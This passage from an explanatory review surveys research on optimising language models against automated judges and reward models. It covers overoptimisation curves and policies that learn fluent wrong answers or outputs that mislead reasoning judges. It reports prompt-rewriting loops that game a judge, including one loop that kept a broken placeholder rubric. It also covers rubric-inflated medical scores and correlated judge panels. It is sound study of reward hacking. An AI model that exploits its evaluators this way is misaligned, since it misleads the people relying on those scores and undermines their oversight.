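These systems can therefore carry useful information from one person's memory to other people. But Bontrager and colleagues warn that the faces on the screen would probably influence a witness's memory of the criminal. The witness could then become more satisfied with each round while both the picture and the memory moved away from the real face.

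Combining several witnesses' composites improves the likeness. Bruce, Ness and colleagues (2002), in *Four heads are better than one*, blended composites that four people had made with a system that doesn't use evolution. Raters found the blend a better likeness than the average single composite and as good as the best one.

A 2010 study by Valentine and colleagues used EFIT-V to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of adding people. Participants correctly named 24% of single composites, 32% of blends of four composites by the same person, and 44% of blends of four by different people.

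## What happens when an AI system is optimised against one fixed judge?

Unlike people, language models don't tire of judging. In one of the experiments below, the same judge evaluated at least 9,600 answers in every training run, whereas a person evaluates about 400 candidates in a long session of interactive evolution.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the classic result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They treated one reward model's scores as the true standard, trained other reward models to imitate them, and optimised language models against the imitations. The imitation's score (the proxy score) kept rising, while the score from the true standard (the reference score) rose at first and then fell. The fall was smaller when the imitation was a larger model.

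A falling reference score shows that the search has found errors that the training judge makes and the reference judge doesn't. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias can't cause the fall, because it moves a judge's whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Opposite movement in the two judges' curves is therefore better evidence of overfitting than a wide gap between them. If both curves rise, the system may have improved, or it may have found an error that both judges make. Telling these apart requires a different kind of check, such as a list of correct answers.

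### Convincing answers, wrong sums

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems with known answers. The reward came from a frozen judge, another language model that saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The judge assessed whether the final answer was right, and a more confident yes earned a higher reward. Wang used GRPO, a common training method in which the model being trained (the policy) writes several solutions to each problem, here eight, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. Wang tested 12 pairings of eight judges with the two policies, running each pairing two to four times.

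Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but the policies got no better at mathematics. Average accuracy on held-out problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points at any stage in any pairing, and in several it fell sharply.

| Judge | Judge's skill before training | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
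| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |

*The smaller policy on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps. Skill is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A fooled fraction of 0 means the judge accepts no more wrong answers than at the start, and 1 means it accepts all of them.*

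Wang also trained both policies with a reward for correct answers instead of a judge's verdict. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the training method could improve it. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which chance could explain. Its failure to improve under the judges is therefore weak evidence about them, unlike its collapse to 9% and 2% under the two weakest Qwen and OLMo judges. The best judge did little or no harm to the larger policy, which ended at 61% correct with that judge and 65% with the correct-answer reward, a small difference on 200 problems.

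A team that watched only the training runs could easily have missed the problem. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the share of correct answers rose during training, for example from 24% to 39% for the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. A policy chooses its words partly at random during training, and training reduced this randomness, so the policy gave its most likely answer more often. In the four pairings Wang checked after 50 steps, accuracy with random sampling had risen by 12 to 23 points, but the accuracy of the most likely answers had changed by less than 4 points.

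Judges with more initial skill tended to have lower fooled fractions, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14 and is probably too narrow, because the pairings share judges and policies. Within each family, the larger judge also had a lower fooled fraction, but size was a poor predictor across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

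Wang found evidence against some researchers' expectation that a judge takes longer to fool when its ability exceeds the policy's by more. The smaller policy under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge reached a fooled fraction of one half 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy under the 7-billion-parameter one, even though the first pairing had the wider gap in ability. A second planned comparison gave a result in the same direction. Even so, 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own skill. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as its policy did.

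Most of the wrong answers the judge accepted were ordinary mistakes in fluent prose. One was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Wang had an AI agent classify 220 of these answers. It found that 127 had set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic error.

To test whether another judge would catch these mistakes, Wang gave wrong answers from the Qwen runs to the smaller Llama judge, which had played no part in those runs. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies, so most of those errors were specific to that Qwen judge. Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges sometimes fooled the Llama judge too, with fractions between 0.07 and 0.36, although a few of these were correct answers that the marking program had misread.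 A stronger judge may have fewer errors to exploit and share a larger proportion of them with other judges, but the results are too few and vary too much to establish this. Wang also cites a similar experiment, Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), in which the errors did transfer to other families of judges.

All of Wang's evidence comes from one kind of problem and from small models. The judges also had to answer yes or no immediately, without working out the answer themselves, which makes them easy to fool.

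### When the reference judge makes the same mistake

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring do better. Liu and colleagues followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton but used open-ended requests, which have no list of correct answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the reference judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then used those judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

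Training against judges that scored immediately produced the familiar pattern, in which most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their training judge while the reference score fell for all of them. With larger training judges, the reference score peaked higher and fell later. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent the fall. The high training scores reflected errors peculiar to the training judges, which the reference judge detected.

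With reasoning judges, the reference score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, without falling, so the usual test showed no overfitting. But when Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from one of the policies trained this way, they found that it had learned to mislead the judges instead of answering better.

The reference judge had the same weakness as the training judge, and so did a third model, GPT-4.1. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which put an 8-billion-parameter model ahead of several leading systems. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions to warn it about the pattern, without success. They also trained a policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. This policy also misled GPT-4.1, scoring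 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts.

These judges were less independent than they look, because OpenAI made both the reference judge and GPT-4.1, and the reasoning judges had learned by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the reference judge's scores alone, the policies trained with those judges scored poorly with the reference judge.

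| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policy's final reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, learned from scores only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4 billion, imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Low |
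| 8 billion, imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

*Agreement on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.*

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers did not predict the reference score after training. The judge with the highest agreement led to a low reference score, and one of the judges with the lowest agreement led to a high one. One possible explanation is that imitation passed on the reference judge's errors along with its standards. The policy could then exploit only errors that both judges made, which would raise both scores.

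### Loops that rewrite prompts and programs

A prompt-rewriting loop may make only a handful of changes, but the model that writes them can read the judge's verdicts and tailor each change to the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the field report in which one change raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, the judge compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer. The judge favoured certain standard terms, and in one contract review it failed a correct explanation because an expected phrase was missing. The optimising model then rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a block of these terms, although nothing in the record of earlier changes had pointed to this weakness in the judge.

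Every judge and agent in the field report came from a single model family, so the report can't show whether a judge from another family would have been as easy to get high scores from. Two other failures in the report would have happened with any judge. In one, a software fault had marked some faulty contracts as compliant. Because the system disagreed with these labels, the optimising model deleted the correct rules on tax clauses from the prompt. In the other, the optimising model replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the software recorded each one as a 3 out of 5. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores had been, so the loop kept the placeholder.

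The field report also describes an attempt to repair a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5 and was too generous. It gave 4 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. A loop tuned the judge's prompt on 15 folders of code, after which its scores exactly matched those of senior engineers on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 folders, it matched the reference scores on only 51.9%. If the full set includes the original 15 and the judge did equally well on them, it matched only about 16 of the other 39. The search was optimising the judge itself, and it had overfitted to a small set of human scores. Some of the drop may instead be because a model had produced the reference scores for those 39 folders.

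Six versions of the prompt, tested on all 54 folders, gave these results:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on scores for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for leaks in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
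| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after it | 28 | 0.57 |

The field report concludes that changing the order of a judge's output repairs it but rewording its rubric doesn't. The counts support the claim about rewording better than the claim about order. Four rounds of rewording changed the result by at most two folders, and the sixth version beat the original by only three. The average error improved more clearly. But each version was run only once, and choosing the best of six on the same 54 folders can slightly exaggerate its advantage (the winner's curse).

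In the keep-the-best loop that Gozel ran on programs, the gap between score and correctness on the range-merging task appeared in the first round, rather than building up gradually, and never closed. The model writing the programs made the mistake from the start. The judge accepted it and the visible tests had no case that would expose it, so nothing in the selection process favoured programs without it.

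The search did better on the duration parser, even though the judge could never write a correct one itself. In two runs, 37 and 41 of the 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests, yet every program in the last round of both runs was correct. Half of each score came from tests, which may have helped. On the other two tasks, the programs were correct from the first round and no gap appeared. A judge's error matters only when the search produces programs whose scores can rise because of it.

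### A lenient judge and a strict one

If an optimisation loop mainly fits its judge's taste, the gains should shrink when another judge scores the result. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tested this on open questions from Swiss law exams. They optimised the prompts of four models over six rounds. In each round, a model read the judge's comments on weak answers and revised the prompt, and the loop kept the version that scored best on 240 questions. They ran the loop once with DeepSeek-V3, a strict judge, and once with Qwen3-32B, a lenient one. Both judges then scored the final prompts on 2,541 new questions.

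| Model answering the questions | Tuned to strict judge, scored by strict | Tuned to strict judge, scored by lenient | Tuned to lenient judge, scored by lenient | Tuned to lenient judge, scored by strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.40 | +2.31 | +5.45 | +7.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.79 | +1.00 | +4.20 | +3.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +4.72 | +3.21 | +6.51 | +3.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | +5.97 | +5.77 | +6.74 | +12.06 |
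| Average | +4.22 | +3.07 | +5.73 | +6.66 |

*Gains over the benchmark's standard prompt, in points out of 100.*

Every gain carried over to the other judge at least in part. Prompts tuned to the strict judge kept about three quarters of their average gain under the lenient one. Prompts tuned to the lenient judge gained more under the strict judge than under their own. For three of the four models, they also scored higher under the strict judge than the prompts tuned to it did.

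Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' comments. The strict judge mostly objected to things an answer shouldn't have included, so the prompts filled up with narrow prohibitions, such as a warning not to stray from one article of the criminal code to two others. The lenient judge mostly pointed out what was missing, and its prompts described a general way to structure a legal analysis. Severity alone could hardly affect the choice of prompt.

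They recommend that developers optimise with lenient judges. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the experiment used only one lenient judge and one severe one, and the two differ in much more than severity. For example, Qwen3-32B may write more useful comments. Each combination of model and judge also had only one run, so a lucky rewrite could account for a difference of a point or two.

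Most of what these loops found therefore scored well with both judges, which could mean that the answers were better or that the judges shared a bias. The ten answers with the largest gains looked better to Elganayni and colleagues and followed the method that German-speaking law schools teach. But those ten were the most likely to look better, and no outside lawyer marked a random sample. All of the improved answers were also longer.

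### A preference that leaves no visible trace

A judge can pass on a preference that no reader could find in the outputs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model that had been either told that it loved a particular animal, such as elephants, or trained further to prefer it. It scored each list by how probable it found the text. Runs came in pairs that differed only in the judge's animal. Each model trained for 80 steps on the scores alone, apart from a penalty for any list that named either animal. Kim and Choi then measured how far the two trained models in each pair differed in their preference between the animals.

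Of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 17 showed a clear shift towards the judge's favourite. In six of these, the lists contained only numbers. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations the animal the model actually named hardly changed. But the shift disappeared when Kim and Choi removed from the reward only the part on which the two judges differed, so the preference must have reached the model through the scores.

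The judge's preference for an animal passed to the model through a slight bias in the probabilities the judge assigned. Judges favoured invented syllables that shared letters with their animal's name, and among numbers they favoured larger or smaller values. Judges built on a different family of models had similar biases but favoured different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from them. This is an extreme case of a judge-specific preference, since it has an effect only when the judge and the model it trains are closely related.

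Kim and Choi also report that when judges preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the models' answers took on some of these traits. A faint preference for elephants matters little to an ordinary team. The harder problem is that a team checking a list of numbers for the judge's known preferences would find nothing wrong.

### Higher marks for worse medical advice

In two studies of medical chatbots, the most damaging errors came from the rubric, so they affected any judge who used it. Mahmoud and colleagues also found errors by the training judge. Every 25 steps, they measured how often all three outside judges disagreed with the training judge about criteria it had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The measure counts only errors that none of the outside judges share,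 so it excludes errors that all four judges make. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

Even when trained against the strong judge, the model gave worse answers in important respects. The three outside judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted material. These results come from a single training run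 per setting.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal over three runs and examined how the rubric caused it. The usual reward adds up the criteria an answer satisfies, so an answer can miss the most important one and make up the points elsewhere. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming an item from the rubric without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

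Training had the effect expected from these numbers. The score on ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on separate physician-written criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

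The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- Shortening the answers by 42% raised the score on the physicians' criteria only from 26.0 to 27.1.
- Giving credit for a group of criteria only when an answer met all of them, with the wording unchanged, raised it to 34.9.
- Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score raised it to 36.7.

The way the points are combined therefore explains part of the damage, but grouping the criteria recovered only about a third of the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the rubrics omit important faults, could also account for some of the rest. Training also widened a disagreement between judges. Before training, a judge from the same model family as the training judge approved the answer on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria where the outside judge did not. After training, it did so on nearly half.

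Two outside judges also compared the trained and original models without a rubric. They agreed on medicine and writing but gave opposite verdicts on science.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The science model's training would have looked like a great success to a team using only the first judge and a failure to a team using only the second, so at least one judge has a strong preference that the other lacks. Because the judges agreed on medicine, a quirk of one judge is an unlikely explanation for that result.

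Physicians wrote the criteria behind the drop from 54.1 to 26.0, but a language model applied them. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, also point out that neither study measured harm to patients. They cite a test of eight designs for model judges, which detected added or altered facts in clinical notes well but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed. Telling the judges to check for completeness didn't solve the problem. A team that used such a judge to choose prompts for a note-writing system could end up with notes that omit more information, such as the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A second judge of the same kind would probably miss the omission too.

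## How much does a larger panel help?

Averaging k judges divides the variance of their errors by k only if those errors are independent, and in practice judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Survey statisticians have long had a correction for this, because ten people from one family tell a pollster less than ten strangers do. If the errors of k judges have equal variance and an average correlation of r, the panel's average score is as accurate as the average of

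n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. This is the panel's *effective number of judges*. It equals k when r is 0, but for any positive r it stays below 1/r however many judges the team adds. At r = 0.2, twelve judges are worth 3.75 and no panel is worth more than 5. The linear model with a shared deviation of S = 1 and separate deviations of D = 4 has exactly this correlation, which is why twelve judges reached only 65% of the attainable quality there instead of 87%.

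### Nine judges worth two

Three studies measured r for panels of language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, July 2026) had seven models, each with three prompts, check whether product descriptions supported a stated property such as colour. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) asked five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, to choose the better of two answers. It also tested three leading models from different companies.

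| Panel | What counted as an error | r | Worth | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models | Disagreeing with the majority of 100 people | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| Scarinci: 7 models × 3 prompts | Disagreeing with a reference label that partly depends on the panel | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Hossain: 5 open models × 2 prompts | Voting against a trusted preference label | 0.206 | 3.51 | 4.9 |
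| Hossain: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Voting against a trusted preference label | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.8 |

Kohli's first five judges were already equivalent to 1.96 independent judges, so the last four added very little. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for nine simulated independent judges with the same individual error rates. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, although a team needs trusted labels to identify that judge.

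The Amazon panel was 95.2% accurate, compared with 92.1% for its best member. But the reference labels favoured the panel, because experts reviewed only the 11% of cases where its majority contradicted the label from the program that had generated the data. In all other cases, that label stood. An expert later audited 400 of the unreviewed cases and found 12 wrong labels, so the panel's advantage is probably real but somewhat inflated.

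Mistakes in the reference labels can also inflate r. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that independent noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. This seems to have little effect on Hossain and colleagues' figure, since reversing up to 10% of their labels raised r only from 0.208 to 0.226. Kohli's panel was still worth only 2.67 judges on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

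Ten people drawn from Kohli's annotators would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the data set. Kohli concludes that the shortage of independent votes is specific to language models. The comparison favors people, though, because the same crowd supplied both the annotators and the standard for correctness, so its majority was right by definition.

### Which judges to add

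Adding prompts for the same model helps less than adding models. In the Amazon study, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between models. By the formula, one model with three prompts is worth 1.46 independent judges, and three models with one prompt each are worth 1.79. Their average accuracies were 89.9% and 91.8%, respectively.

Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independence. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 across companies. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

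The effective number of judges measures redundancy, not accuracy. On 400 pairs of answers that both panels judged, Hossain and colleagues' ten open-weight judges had an effective number of 3.75, and their majority was right 60% of the time, counting ties as wrong. The three leading models had an effective number of only 1.41 but were the better panel, because their majority was right 93% of the time. Adding weaker judges to strong ones can still help when the gap between them is smaller. On a set of safety questions, a mixed panel of eleven was right 71% of the time, against 68% for the three leading models.

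### What two effective judges are worth to a search

In the linear model, suppose each judge's deviations from the true weights have a total squared length of 5. A search with one judge then reaches 41% of the attainable quality. Nine independent judges would raise this to 80%. If the judges have a correlation of 0.391, nine would raise it only to 55%, and an unlimited number to 58%. That correlation comes from right-or-wrong verdicts on sentences, so judges' tastes in chatbot answers may overlap more or less.

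Afrin and Shihab give a more general bound. When a search picks the highest average score among K candidates, and the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most

√(2 × v × ln K)

on average, apart from any constant offset. Here v is the variance of the panel's average error, which is one judge's variance divided by n_eff if the errors follow a bell curve. A panel worth 2.18 judges can therefore compare 93 candidates with the same guarantee that one judge gives for eight. Nine independent judges could compare 134 million.

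The bound still holds when earlier scores influence the next candidates, but only if the errors still meet the same assumptions conditional on all earlier candidates and scores. That condition fails once the search produces candidates that exploit a weakness in the panel.

### What reward-model ensembles could and couldn't fix

The early experiments with panels as training targets used reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton but combined the scores of five small imitation reward models. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so they differed only because of random choices in training. The researchers also reversed a quarter of the labels to simulate human disagreement.

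With these noisy labels, a search that picked the best of up to 12,500 answers still overfitted to the average of the five scores. Using the lowest score instead prevented this, as did subtracting a penalty for disagreement. All three methods improved the final true score, by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty reduced overfitting, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

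Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch and made five reward models from each version. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but they gave different scores to answers that a search had selected. When one of the larger reward models was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, the score it gave rose by 2.21 points. Scores from reward models with the same pretraining rose 89% as much, and scores from those with different pretraining rose 76% as much.

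Preference data don't determine how a reward model should score unusual answers, and models with the same pretraining tend to score them similarly. A panel of five reward models therefore worked better when each came from a different pretraining run. A larger reward model rated the summaries chosen by that panel's average score above the original model's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model.

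Even the more varied panels left some errors untouched:

- Chatbot answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50% after training.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

All the reward models in a panel favoured these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models in an ensemble disagree usefully about closely matched answers near their training data, but can all be wrong in the same direction about answers far from it.

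### Training against a panel of language models

Panels of prompted language models have the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one, but accuracy on school mathematics still rose and then fell while the panel's reward kept rising. A panel should help more against errors like those of Wang's weakest Qwen judge, which a judge from another family rarely made.

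Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, traced one shared error from the judges into the trained models. They taught two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, half a point for "I don't know", and nothing for a rejected answer. Lenient judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter.

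The strict judges then rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states. After training against one such judge, a model that had always named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire replied "I don't know". Across four judges, the two models refused to name between 53% and 98% of the former capitals they had known.

A panel didn't solve this problem, because the judges tended to wrongly reject the same answers. When one of the four judges wrongly rejected an answer, at least two of the other three rejected it too in 76 to 88% of cases. With a majority vote of five judges as the reward, the models refused to answer for 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Those rates were only 9% and 11% when Yue and Vance used no judge and instead rewarded each model for giving the answer most common among its own samples from before training.

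*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions with one or two judges. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader of the results, so they had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, grade the same answers again.

| Training judge or judges | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
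|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 36.35 | 35.45 | −0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 34.68 | 32.18 | −2.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |

*Scores out of 100 on the English questions of HealthBench. Both two-judge runs also ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.*

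The model trained against the best panel kept nearly all of its score and still came first, while the model trained against GPT-4o alone lost five points. Having two judges doesn't explain the difference, because the model trained against DeepSeek alone lost even less, and the model trained against the other panel lost more than those trained against either of its judges alone. The two models trained against a single GPT judge lost the most, so the first grader probably gave higher scores to answers that suited its own family.

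Averaging the two judges' ratings didn't help. With DeepSeek and Gemini, the average produced a score of 30.7, between the 29.6 and 33.8 that the two judges produced alone. The gain appeared only when training ignored answers whose ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, and it was also sensitive to the exact threshold. On a subset of 1,000 questions, thresholds of 25%, 30% and 35% gave scores of 30.1, 33.0 and 27.3, against 31.4 with no threshold. Such large changes between nearby thresholds suggest that luck in individual training runs plays a large part.

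### What each way of combining scores encourages

A search optimizes the judges' combined score, and different rules for combining scores favour different answers. Suppose five judges each score four answers from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance | Drop if scores differ by more than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.6 | 3 | 3.5 | Kept |
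| Bad, but fools three judges | 5, 5, 5, 2, 2 | 3.8 | 2 | 2.7 | Dropped |
| Excellent, but one judge misreads it | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.2 | 1 | 2.9 | Dropped |
| Bad, but fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 | Kept |

*Invented scores.*

Ranking by **the mean** finds the excellent answer here, but it also puts the answer that fools three judges above the sound one. A search can therefore succeed by getting very high scores from only some of the judges. If scores have no upper limit, fooling a single judge may be enough.

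Taking **the lowest score** forces the search to satisfy every judge, which rules out answers that fool only some of them. It also lets one mistaken judge veto an excellent answer. If one judge is much harsher than the rest, that judge's score is nearly always the lowest, so the panel acts like a single judge. Using the mean score avoids this problem.

Reward models have a similar problem, because training on comparisons doesn't set the overall level of their scores for a given prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues changed the training to pull scores towards zero, since the lowest score would otherwise be meaningless. The mean then performed best or nearly best in most of their tests, and the lowest score generally did worse. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on one summarisation task. Coste and colleagues also used small reward models, and their labels were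 noisy, which left more errors for the cautious rules to correct.

A penalty for disagreement favors answers that all the judges rate similarly, including conventional answers and shared mistakes. In the example, the answer that fools every judge ranks first under this penalty. Afrin and Shihab show that no such penalty can solve this, because an error that all judges share equally doesn't change how much they disagree.

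In Liu, Harrington and colleagues' training, **dropping a contested answer** meant giving it the average reward of the others in its group, so it was neither encouraged nor discouraged. One answer said that doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although the rubric required the opposite. DeepSeek gave it 1.96 out of 5 and GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99. Dropping it meant that GPT-4o-mini's high rating didn't encourage the answer, but DeepSeek's low rating didn't discourage it either. In four further runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of dropped answers, so correcting for its leniency first might change which answers the rule drops.

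More elaborate rules can help if a team knows how its judges fail. Hossain and colleagues built a test in which a group of judges erred together, then kept the decisions with the most support from outside that group. Precision was 2 to 5 percentage points higher than when they kept the decisions with the largest majorities. The same rule slightly lowered precision when the judges' errors were mostly separate. In Kohli's tests, the established methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges.

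### Why optimised outputs may be worse

The three correlation studies measured errors on fixed collections of items, not on outputs that a search had optimised against the panel. Averaging removes most of the errors that judges make independently, so a search that maximises the average mainly finds outputs that benefit from shared errors. If quality and errors are normally distributed and one common error accounts for the correlation, shared error makes up a fraction r × n_eff of the amount by which the panel overrates the winner. For nine judges with r = 0.391, shared error makes up 39% of the variance of one judge's errors but 85% of this overrating, so a new judge of the same kind would, on average, overrate the winner by 85% as much as the panel does.

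Optimisation can also make a rare shared error common. Suppose every judge gives a small bonus to lists. The variance this adds to the shared error is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the proportion of answers that are lists. In Eisenstein and colleagues' chatbots, lists rose from 8% of answers before training to 50% after, which raises p × (1 − p) from 0.07 to 0.25. The same preference therefore contributes more than three times as much shared variance after optimisation.

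If every answer becomes a list, however, this variance falls to zero. A correlation measured on those answers would not reflect the bonus, even though the bonus inflates every score. A low correlation among the finalists therefore does not prove that the panel has judged them well. In Hossain and colleagues' test with a group of judges that erred together, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 as these shared errors became more common. The panel appeared to be worth 6.0 judges, up from 3.4, while its majority decisions became less reliable.

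Optimising against one judge can reduce agreement among the judges. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about a policy's answers as it trained against one of them, because training exploited errors that the others didn't share. Rising shared error is mainly a concern when optimising against the whole panel.

The panel's scores alone are not enough to determine how large the judges' shared error is. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary amount to each candidate's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error on that candidate. The scores stay the same, so they are consistent with both the original and the altered values. Estimating the shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the panel. Afrin and Shihab recommend two sources that fail in different ways, such as an exact test of correctness and a held-out judge.

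## Does rotating evaluators help?

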